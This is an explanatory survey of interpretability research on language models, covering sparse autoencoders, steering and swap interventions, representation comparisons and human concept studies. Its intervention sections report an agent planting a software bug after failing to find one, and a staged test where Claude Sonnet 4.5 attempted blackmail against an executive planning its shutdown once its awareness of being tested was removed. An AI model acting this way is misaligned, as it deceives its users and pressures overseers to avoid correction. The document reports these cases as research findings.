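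Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a circle. The autoencoders divided the circle into arcs, each with its own feature, and larger dictionaries produced shorter arcs because extra features reduce the penalty on total feature activity. If the feature directions are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1 needs an activity of 0.71 from each of two features, for a total of 1.41. With another direction at 45 degrees, the point needs only one feature with an activity of 1. The loss kept falling as features were added, until the circle had dozens of them.

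This could use up most of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of dividing a fixed number of features among concepts to minimize

total loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

Here pᵢ is how often concept i occurs, nᵢ is the number of dictionary features assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains. For a simple concept, the loss drops with the first feature and then stays the same. For a curved one, it may keep falling slowly with each additional feature. If the curved concept is common enough, assigning it another feature reduces the total loss more than assigning a first feature to a rare concept. In one simulation, a single curved concept took up so many features that a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

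Whether this happens depends on the shape. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders did not divide the circle into arcs, and the loss soon levelled off. Nobody knows the shapes and frequencies of the concepts in a real network, so Michaud and colleagues leave open whether it happens there.

Curved concepts could also help explain the effect of the seed, since two dictionaries might divide the same circle at different points without either being wrong. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a similar argument by Bhalla and colleagues (2026) that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid sets of directions.

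### What a feature owes to the dictionary

The penalty can affect whether a dictionary contains one feature or two. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders on the network that contains the disputed neuron for cats and cars. One neuron in that network responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. A stronger penalty weakened the double feature and strengthened the two single ones. Gorton suspected that the double feature was a failure of the method, but the experiment cannot show which version the network uses.

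A different result from the same study supports the method. Earlier researchers had found a family of neurons that detect curves at various orientations, but no neurons for some orientations. The autoencoder found features for several of the missing ones. This is more convincing than a feature with a plausible description, because researchers could already predict from the known neurons what the missing detectors should respond to.

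The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A smaller dictionary for the same language model would have to group these contexts more broadly, so the number of features in a dictionary is a poor estimate of the number of concepts in the network.

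In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the tests with different seeds. Shani argues that developers should deliberately build concepts into language models, because recovered features are far less stable than human concepts and combine far less systematically. Shani also infers that much of the recovered structure is specific to individual models. The tests cannot show this, because they changed only the autoencoder's seed and kept the same language model. Bricken and colleagues did train a second language model from a different seed. Its dictionary also contained a feature for Arabic script, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

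The strongest evidence that a feature belongs to the network is its effect on the output. An autoencoder learns only from the activations, not from how the model later uses them, so the features it finds need not affect the output. When the researchers set the Arabic feature to zero, however, the one-layer model got worse at predicting Arabic text. A feature that has such an effect, reappears with other seeds, and has no counterpart in a random network very probably reflects something the network has learned. Its exact boundaries may still depend on the penalty and the size of the dictionary.

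Sparse autoencoders are most useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for. For a concept they can already name, a probe may work better, and Feldhus and Kopf cite a 2025 study in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. Failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks it. If a safety researcher finds no feature for deception in one dictionary, a dictionary trained from another seed might still contain one.

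## Changing a concept inside a network and watching its output

To check whether a network uses a direction found by a probe or sparse autoencoder, researchers keep the input the same, change the activation partway through the network, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the output changes, the part they altered must affect it.

A concept can be readable from a model's activations during a task even when changing it there does not change the output. In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in various languages, each with four kinds of task. They could read the name of the language from the activations about equally often in all four. For a Spanish passage, they then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations while the model read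 the question. The model now answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence in the middle of the text. The swap did not change the passage itself, so the model could probably get the language from there for these two tasks.

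### Removing, adding and swapping

Most interventions are versions of three operations. Here h is a layer's activation and v is a concept direction of length 1.

- **Ablation** removes the concept: h ← h − (h · v)v.
- **Steering** adds the concept: h ← h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activation away from the concept.
- **Activation patching** copies an activation from another input: h(x) ← h(x′). Researchers run the network on x′, save the activation at one place, then run the network on x and put the saved activation in the same place.

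If h is (5, 4) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h · v is 6.2. Ablation leaves (1.28, −0.96), and steering with α = 5 gives (8, 8). Ablation tests whether the network needs the concept for its answer, and steering tests whether adding more of the concept is enough to change the answer. Patching shows whether a difference between two inputs affects the output through the patched location.

Patching a whole activation to change one concept also replaces everything else the activation encodes. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used a narrower swap, which exchanges the amounts of two concepts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the animal as a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

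Suppose a layer has three neurons, the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2.3, 0.4, 5). The swap has three steps:

1. Find how much of each direction the activation contains. Here it is 2 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", because 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.3, 0.4, 0).
2. Exchange the two amounts: 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.7, 1.6, 0).
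3. Put back the part that neither direction covers, which gives (1.7, 1.6, 5), and let the later layers continue from there.

In the real model, this swap changed the most likely answer from 8 to 6.

### Amplified features in 2024

In the best-known intervention, Templeton and colleagues held Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activity. The model then described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form. Anthropic let the public chat with a similar version for a day, and it brought up the bridge in reply to almost anything.

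Their feature for errors in code gave a more informative result. When they raised it on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they pushed it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the fault. A feature that merely promoted the word "error" would not have this second effect.

### Tracing a computation step by step

Amplifying one feature does not show how several concepts work together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace whole computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They built a substitute model that uses learned features in place of neurons. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features raised or lowered others, then tested the graph by changing those features in the original model.

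In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model output Sacramento.

They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features represented which language to answer in. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in each language. This is good evidence that part of the model's computation uses concepts the three languages share.

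In a third test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and a feature for this word was already active before the model began the line. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

A model's own account of how it got an answer can't replace such tests. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum and another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, of carrying the 1.

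These examples are the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also describe the substitute model, so researchers need interventions to check whether they apply to the original.

### The words a model is ready to use

For the 2026 study, Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions that correspond to words the model might produce, whether or not it does so in a given text. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in a layer's activation would affect the score for that token, at the same place in the text or later. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

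J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

v(token) = u(token) × J

Here h_final is the activation after the last layer, and u(token) is the list of weights that turns it into the token's score. Suppose raising one neuron slightly raises the later score for "spider" at a rate of 0.9 in one text, 0.1 in a second and 0.2 in a third. The neuron's entry in the "spider" direction is then the average, 0.4. Averaging keeps the effect a direction has in general and drops effects specific to one text.

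The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens because the table of derivatives J is known in mathematics as a Jacobian. The results make sense from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end. At any point in a text, about 25 of these directions are typically active, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

Some of the effects are unsurprising, given how the researchers chose the directions. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Sonnet 4.5 answered "soccer", but it answered "rugby" after the researchers swapped one concept for the other. The results are more interesting for concepts that the model uses without naming, such as the spider. In 50 such two-step questions, the researchers swapped the hidden concept for a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the new concept became the most likely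 one in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps also affected Sonnet 4.5's planning and its answers in Chinese. The model had ended a couplet with "coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" inside the model, it wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, swapping the English directions for "big" and "long" changed its answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

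The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the answer, 8. If so, the swap would not show that the model reasons in two steps. Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the hidden concept with swaps of the answer in different layers. Swaps of the hidden concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal first.

They also tested whether other directions would have worked as well. For each hidden concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part explained only 10 to 15% of the variation, but it produced most of the effect.

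| What the researchers swapped in 90 two-step questions | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two concepts' names | 60% |
| The lens part of the averaged activations | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens directions held at their original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder worked mainly because later layers used it to rebuild the concept along the lens directions.

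If many parts of the model use the same direction for a concept, one swap should change the answers to many questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Swaps of countries worked best, while swaps of number words worked poorly. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly active along its lens direction.

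Some tasks don't seem to need these directions. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines of text at a regular width even though the lens shows no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't change where the model broke its lines.

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, across a range of layers. They left in place the directions for words the model was about to produce, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words. Even with the widest range of layers, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less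 when it could write out the intermediate steps.

They also used the lens to change behaviour. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. It then reported more honestly even when nobody interrupted it. In a test where an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 lens directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Removing them had no effect on the model without the extra training, so it probably did not just damage the model's ability to be honest.

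### Outside criticism of the 2026 study

Anthropic invited several experts to comment on the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) were mostly impressed but disagreed about how much it had established. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when a "global workspace" makes it available to many specialized processes in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

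Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two other researchers on AI consciousness accept that some of the model's representations are unusually available for reports and reasoning, but are less sure that these belong to one unified system. The lens selects directions that make words more likely, so it might collect many influential directions that have little else in common. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, are more enthusiastic but note that the model lacks the recurrent activity that sustains thoughts in the brain.

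Nanda wrote the third commentary and tried to replicate the results with two trainees. He thinks there is good evidence for a working memory that holds intermediate steps. His team reproduced the multilingual results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a public model, and found a weak effect on which item the model named. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or because the model is less capable.

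On the two-step questions, swapping the hidden concept worked, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus a direction for "capital city", a model can combine the two without first identifying the country. For Anthropic's models, he thinks the timing of the swaps is evidence against this explanation.

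*J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clearer failure. In GPT-2, the new lens ranked the correct answer lower than the older logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. The logit lens treats an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer. Calculating the new lens from 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. Too few texts are probably not the reason for the failure, since Nanda notes that ten worked almost as well as 1,000 in Anthropic's own comparison. But GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and may do little of the reasoning that the new lens is meant to detect.

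### Matching a network with a causal model

Most of these experiments change one concept at a time. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to test an explanation of a whole computation. Researchers write the explanation as a small causal model, with variables and rules for how each determines the next, and assign each variable to a place in the network. They then replace a variable's value with the one it takes on a different input, and make the same swap at the matching place in the network. The network implements the model if such swaps always lead to the same output in both.

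A prompt from the 2026 study, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, can serve as an example. The obvious causal model for problems of the form (a + b) × c + d has two intermediate variables:

S = a + b

P = S × c

answer = P + d

For the prompt, S is 21, P is 42 and the answer is 49. A second problem, (3 + 7) × 5 + 1, gives S = 10, P = 50 and an answer of 51. Researchers can now make two predictions about what happens when they copy a value from the second problem into the first:

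| Variable copied | Answer in the causal model |
|---|---|
| S = 10 | 10 × 2 + 7 = 27 |
| P = 50 | 50 + 7 = 57 |

They then copy the activation from the place assigned to S and check whether the network answers 27. They do the same for P and check for 57.

Correct answers to ordinary problems would not show that the network computes S, because it could get the same answers by multiplying out the brackets and calculating a × c + b × c + d. If it did, copying a × c from the second problem would give 15 + 34 + 7 = 56, so swaps can distinguish the two methods.

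In Opus 4.5, the lens showed 21 first, then 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues used activation patching to confirm that these layers mattered for the calculation. This supports the order in the causal model, but the evidence would be stronger if the network's outputs matched the causal model's for many different swaps.

Large networks rarely match a simple model on every swap, so researchers usually report how often the two agree. On the two-step questions, Sonnet 4.5 matched on 70% of swaps. The failures could mean that Sonnet sometimes reaches its answer differently, or that the lens directions are imprecise. Researchers who search through enough combinations of neurons may also find one that fits the swaps by chance, so they need to test it on new inputs.

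### How interventions can mislead

A strong push can produce an activation that never occurs in normal use. The output with the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum may partly have reflected how later layers handle extreme values. Nanda says of his own steering experiments that it is always hard to rule out that the push is just breaking the model. Researchers can compare the result with that of an equally large push in a random direction. Swaps avoid extreme values but can still create odd combinations, as in the spider example, where the later layers received "ant" together with a text about spinning webs.

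Ablation can also make a concept look unimportant when it isn't. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer in a language model and found that a later layer partly made up for the loss. If an ablation has no effect, the network may have a backup it does not normally need.

A large effect does not show that researchers have named the concept correctly. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. They removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They concluded that awareness of being tested had helped prevent blackmail.

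Nanda points out that the ablation may mainly have stopped the model from mentioning a test. A model's output depends on the text it has already written, so leaving out such a mention could change its later decisions. He still expects some effect beyond this, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail even in the runs where it did not mention a test.

The spider example has a simpler version of the same problem, because an answer of 6 fits "insect" or "bee" as well as "ant". Researchers can narrow down the meaning by asking several questions after the same swap. When "China" replaced "France", for example, an answer of "Asia" would have fitted dozens of countries, but Beijing is the capital of only one.

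## Comparing networks with one another and with people

A concept found in one network might be an accident of that network. If many networks arrange the same things in the same way, and people do too, the arrangement more likely reflects something in the data or the world. To test this, researchers need a way to compare systems that share no neurons.

### Tables of distances

Networks are hard to compare neuron by neuron, because the seventh neuron in one doesn't correspond to the seventh in another and their layers may differ in size. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares distances instead. Researchers give both systems the same items, measure how far apart each pair of items is in each system, and correlate the two sets of distances. The distances can come from a network's activations, from brain recordings or from people's ratings of how different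 two things are.

Suppose two networks process pictures of a dog, a wolf and a car:

| Pair | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 9 |
| Wolf and car | 6 | 7 |

The average distance is 4 in network A and 6 in network B. The differences from the average are (−3, 1, 2) and (−4, 3, 1), so the correlation is

(3 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (√14 × √26) = 17 / 19.1 = 0.89

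Some researchers correlate only the order of the distances. Both networks place the dog and the wolf closest together but differ in which pair is farthest apart, so the rank correlation is 0.5. Three items are far too few for either number to mean much, since two random orders of three distances match exactly one time in six.

The choice of measure matters in large studies too. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common alternative to RSA, depends mostly on the broadest differences among the items. Other measures compare only each item's nearest neighbours.

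### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event. Under the hypothesis, a vision model given only the photograph and a language model given only the caption should both come to represent the event itself as they improve.

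To test this, the researchers took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar activations in a vision model. They then found the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model, and calculated how many neighbours matched:

score = neighbours in both sets / 10

If two of the ten nearest pictures belong to the ten nearest captions, the score is 0.2. Huh and colleagues averaged this score over all the pictures, repeated the calculation for every pair of layers and kept the highest result.

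The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched language models more closely. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks were similar to one another, while the weak ones varied more.

The scores between vision and language models reached only 0.16, which means that on average more than eight in ten neighbours differ. The agreement is still real, because unrelated sets of neighbours would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major disagreement.

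They give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealized world of separate events. With certain learning methods, the similarity of two events in the trained network approaches their pointwise mutual information (PMI), apart from a constant:

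PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high when two things occur together more often than chance predicts. Suppose umbrellas and raincoats each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%. By chance they would appear together in only 1%, so their PMI is ln 5, or about 1.6. If every scene has one picture and one caption, the PMI is the same for pictures and captions, so image models and language models should learn the same similarities.

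Huh and colleagues arranged colours by similarity, based on how often they occur together in photographs. This arrangement roughly matched both the one in language models and the way people perceive colours.

But most captions leave out much of the picture, and some statements, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no corresponding picture. Huh and colleagues, who give that example, found that more detailed captions raised the scores, which fits their explanation.

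### Disputes about the evidence

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They preferred a nearest-neighbour measure because it may not matter exactly how similar a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. This argument is reasonable, but the evidence then depends on one kind of measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists this dependence among the hypothesis's unsolved puzzles.

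*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that large networks can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to what they represent. With a fixed number of items, wider layers produce more chance similarity on measures such as CKA. Deeper networks also give researchers more pairs of layers to choose from, and the highest score among 1,000 pairs will be higher by chance than the highest among 100.

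To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly reassigned the captions to the pictures many times and repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They took a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded and treated it as the new zero:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, and anything below the threshold becomes 0. Gröger and colleagues applied this rescaling to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured with nearest neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation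 Hypothesis.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the models agree in detail even on neighbours. If a small collection contains only one other picture of a car, both models will match a car to that picture. In a large collection, the vision model may match it to a car in the same pose, and the language model to a caption about the same make. The team therefore repeated the test with far more pictures.

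| Pictures in the collection | Score for ten neighbours | Score for one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

A score of 0.008 means about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. Pairs of models that both process images, or both process text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size does not explain the sharp drop. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection, the score for vision and language models stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction was still quite coarse.

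Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the trend had continued. For newer models, scores on reasoning and general knowledge tests no longer predicted similarity to a vision model. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

In another test, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into classes. The CKA between vision and language models was 83 to 92% of the CKA between two vision models. The corresponding figure for RSA, which takes the full order of distances into account, was only 51 to 58%. Captions longer than 100 to 250 words did not improve the results further. They interpret this as agreement on broad categories and disagreement on details. However, RSA within single classes reached 77 to 85% of the level between vision models, which fits this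 interpretation less well.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) had been more favourable, concluding that vision and language models share even subtle distinctions and that these match human judgments. The two claims are hard to weigh against each other without a common standard for what counts as subtle.

Networks can also be similar before any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. This resembles the earlier finding that sparse autoencoders for random networks can produce features with good scores. Two random networks with a similar design may preserve the same similarities in the text they receive. That would poorly explain matches between pictures and captions, which share neither pixels nor words.

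Philosophers' questions about meaning also apply here. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models have similar representations but rejects Huh and colleagues' claim that these converge to reality. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, and the paper argues that a distribution is not the kind of thing a representation can converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points to the disjunction problem: if a state occurs with two kinds of thing, correlation alone cannot settle whether it represents one of them or "one or the other". Even if two networks both contained the disputed neuron for cats and cars, their agreement would not show whether it detects a V shape.

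### Moving a concept between models

Similarity scores do not show that two models use a concept in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared the angles between the Jacobian lens directions for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families. The average CKA between models from different families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in the late layers, and was 0.002 when the words were shuffled. But the weights that turn the last activation into word scores gave a CKA of 0.64 by themselves, so the layers before them added only part of the agreement.

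If two models arrange words in the same shape but at different angles, rotating one arrangement should make it fit the other. Murphy and Brostow calculated the best rotation from some of the words, then used it to transfer the directions for other words. Between language models, directions transferred by rotation had 92% of the effect of directions transferred by the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the arrangement.

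The rotation also worked between text and images. The researchers took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only on text, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, which accepts images. When they added the rotated direction to Qwen's activations for a photograph of a dog, the model answered that the picture showed an elephant.

Qwen3-VL had learned from images and text together, which could explain the match, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with image classifiers that had never received text. A direction from a language model raised the score for the right class above almost all others, even though they had not used that class to fit the rotation. The transfer also worked from the classifiers to the language model.

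A transferred direction that changes the output in the predicted way is stronger evidence of shared structure than a similarity score. This result doesn't contradict Koepke and colleagues, since telling elephants from dogs requires only fairly coarse agreement. People chose the classes that the image classifiers learned, so some of the shared structure may come from human categories.

### Human judgments of similarity

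Researchers can't read the activations behind a person's concept of a dog, but they can ask the person which things seem alike. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one that fits least. If most people shown a dog, a wolf and a car pick the car, this is evidence that they consider the dog and the wolf similar.

Changde Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, collected 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects from language models and models that also accept images. They needed 66 numbers per object to predict the choices. Many of these numbers had a clear meaning, such as whether the object is an animal or food. The resulting arrangement of objects resembled the one from human choices and partly matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

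In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people, using ratings from classic psychology experiments on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. The models grouped the items into broad categories much as people do. But people also consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and the distances inside the models reflected such differences only weakly. Shani and colleagues describe a trade-off between saving space by treating all birds alike and keeping the distinctions between them. By their measure, the models compressed the categories more efficiently than people, and they suggest that human concepts keep detail because people need it in varied situations.

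Language models may also miss what people learn through their bodies. Xu and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models rate words. They found strong agreement on features that do not involve the senses or movement, and weaker agreement on those that do, according to *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026).

Chlapanis and colleagues studied abstract words instead. They asked 21 language models to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 nouns, using the same instructions people had received in an earlier study. For "art", someone might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or creativity. Another language model sorted the answers into sensorimotor experience, internal states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations. When people re-sorted the answers from three of the models, the results hardly changed.

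The models gave more verbal associations than people and fewer emotions. The researchers also checked whether models and people mentioned the same kinds of property for the same words, since a model could mention emotions about as often as people do overall, but often for "theory" and rarely for "grief". The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did not do reliably better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

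The 293 words were translations from a German study, which might have lowered the correlation. But a second experiment with different words gave a similar result, with correlations of at most 0.33 for models and 0.91 for people.

The same models did much better at rating words. Chlapanis and colleagues had them rate how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model reached 0.76, close to the human level of 0.89, and larger models did better than small ones.

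The models were the same in both tests, so much of the difference between 0.37 and 0.76 must come from the tasks and the words. A rating question specifies the dimension to consider, while an open question leaves the choice to the model. The odd-one-out task also allows only three answers, which may explain why Du and colleagues found more human-like concepts, although they also used concrete objects instead of abstract words. For sensory features, the difference seems to come from the models. Chlapanis and colleagues found that two Gemma models fell well short of people on these features even when asked about them directly, as Xu and colleagues' results would suggest.

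They also looked inside the Gemma models with sparse autoencoders. For most dimensions, including some sensory ones on which the models' own ratings were poor, they found a feature whose activity correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. The models therefore seem to hold some information about how people relate to words without using it in their answers.

### A comparison with the human hippocampus

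Courellis and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in the human hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, while people worked out a hidden rule. When people succeeded, their neurons represented the rule abstractly, meaning the direction in neural activity that encoded it was similar across situations. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave language models a text version of the task.

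The task uses four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq". For each word, either "left" or "right" is correct. At certain points, all four answers reverse without warning. Someone who has understood this will change all four answers after one mistake, whereas someone who has memorized each word has to relearn them one at a time. Zeng and Wang therefore looked at the next word to appear for the first time after that mistake. They counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on these words was clearly above chance.

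People showed inference more often than the models, and larger models more often than smaller ones. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Zeng and Wang excluded people, but not models, with an overall accuracy below 80%.

They then trained a classifier on the activations to tell which of the two rules applied when certain words appeared, and tested it on other words. They also used the activations to calculate the abstraction score, which neuroscientists call the parallelism score, for the direction between the two rules.

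| | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the classifier on other words | 75% | 85% |
| Abstraction score for the rule | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The word that had appeared could be decoded almost perfectly in both kinds of session, so inference was associated with a clearer representation of the rule specifically. The representation of the rule was most abstract in the later layers.

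Larger models showed inference more often, so model size may explain some of the difference between sessions. Two experiments avoid this problem by changing the models. In one, when Zeng and Wang trained the models on other sequences from the task, the share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and the abstraction score for the rule from 0.48 to 0.64.

In the other experiment, the researchers adjusted the weights only to make the directions for the rule, the response and the outcome more parallel across situations, without training the models to predict the sequences. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%. The change helped most in the later layers, where it raised accuracy on the crucial words by about 21 percentage points. In the early layers, the gain was about 5 points and could have been chance.

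These results suggest that the abstract arrangement helps the models infer the rule. But to make the directions parallel, Zeng and Wang had to sort the activations by which rule applied, so the training also gave the models information about the hidden rule. A control that gave models the same information without training the directions to be parallel would show how much the arrangement itself contributes.

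The likeness to the hippocampus is also quite general. Zeng and Wang found that similar measures rise when models and people make an inference, but they did not match individual activations with brain recordings. The models also differed from people in timing. Even in sessions without inference, a classifier could identify the current rule with about 90% accuracy before the next word appeared, perhaps because the earlier trials were still in the text.

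### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The comparisons so far start with words, objects or tasks that people chose. Lisa Schut and colleagues instead searched for concepts that a network has and people lack. Their *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, published in a journal in 2025, starts with AlphaZero, the chess program in which researchers had earlier used probes to find human concepts.

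AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues looked for directions in its activations that distinguish positions along the continuation it chose from positions along those it rejected. They then discarded most of the directions with two tests:

- To see whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions. They kept the concept if this version then agreed with the full program more often in new positions.
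- To see whether it was new, they checked whether AlphaZero's own games explained the direction better than human games did.

Four leading grandmasters solved puzzles for the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. All four improved, though they received no explanation in words and had to work out each concept from the moves.

The study had only four players, and some of their improvement could come from practice with this kind of puzzle. A grandmaster can also find AlphaZero's move for a different reason. The result still suggests that a direction inside a network can encode something useful that experts can learn, even if it has no name.

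### Right answers from the wrong rule

The same uncertainty affects tests that compare only the answers of people and AI systems. ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles by Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell (2023), tests 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Several puzzles test each concept in different ways, so a trick that works for one should fail on another. People solved 91% of the puzzles, while GPT-4 solved 33%.

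A correct answer can come from the wrong rule. Suppose the intended rule is to remove the smallest shape, and the smallest shape is red in every example. A solver who removes the red shape will be right until a puzzle's smallest shape is another color.

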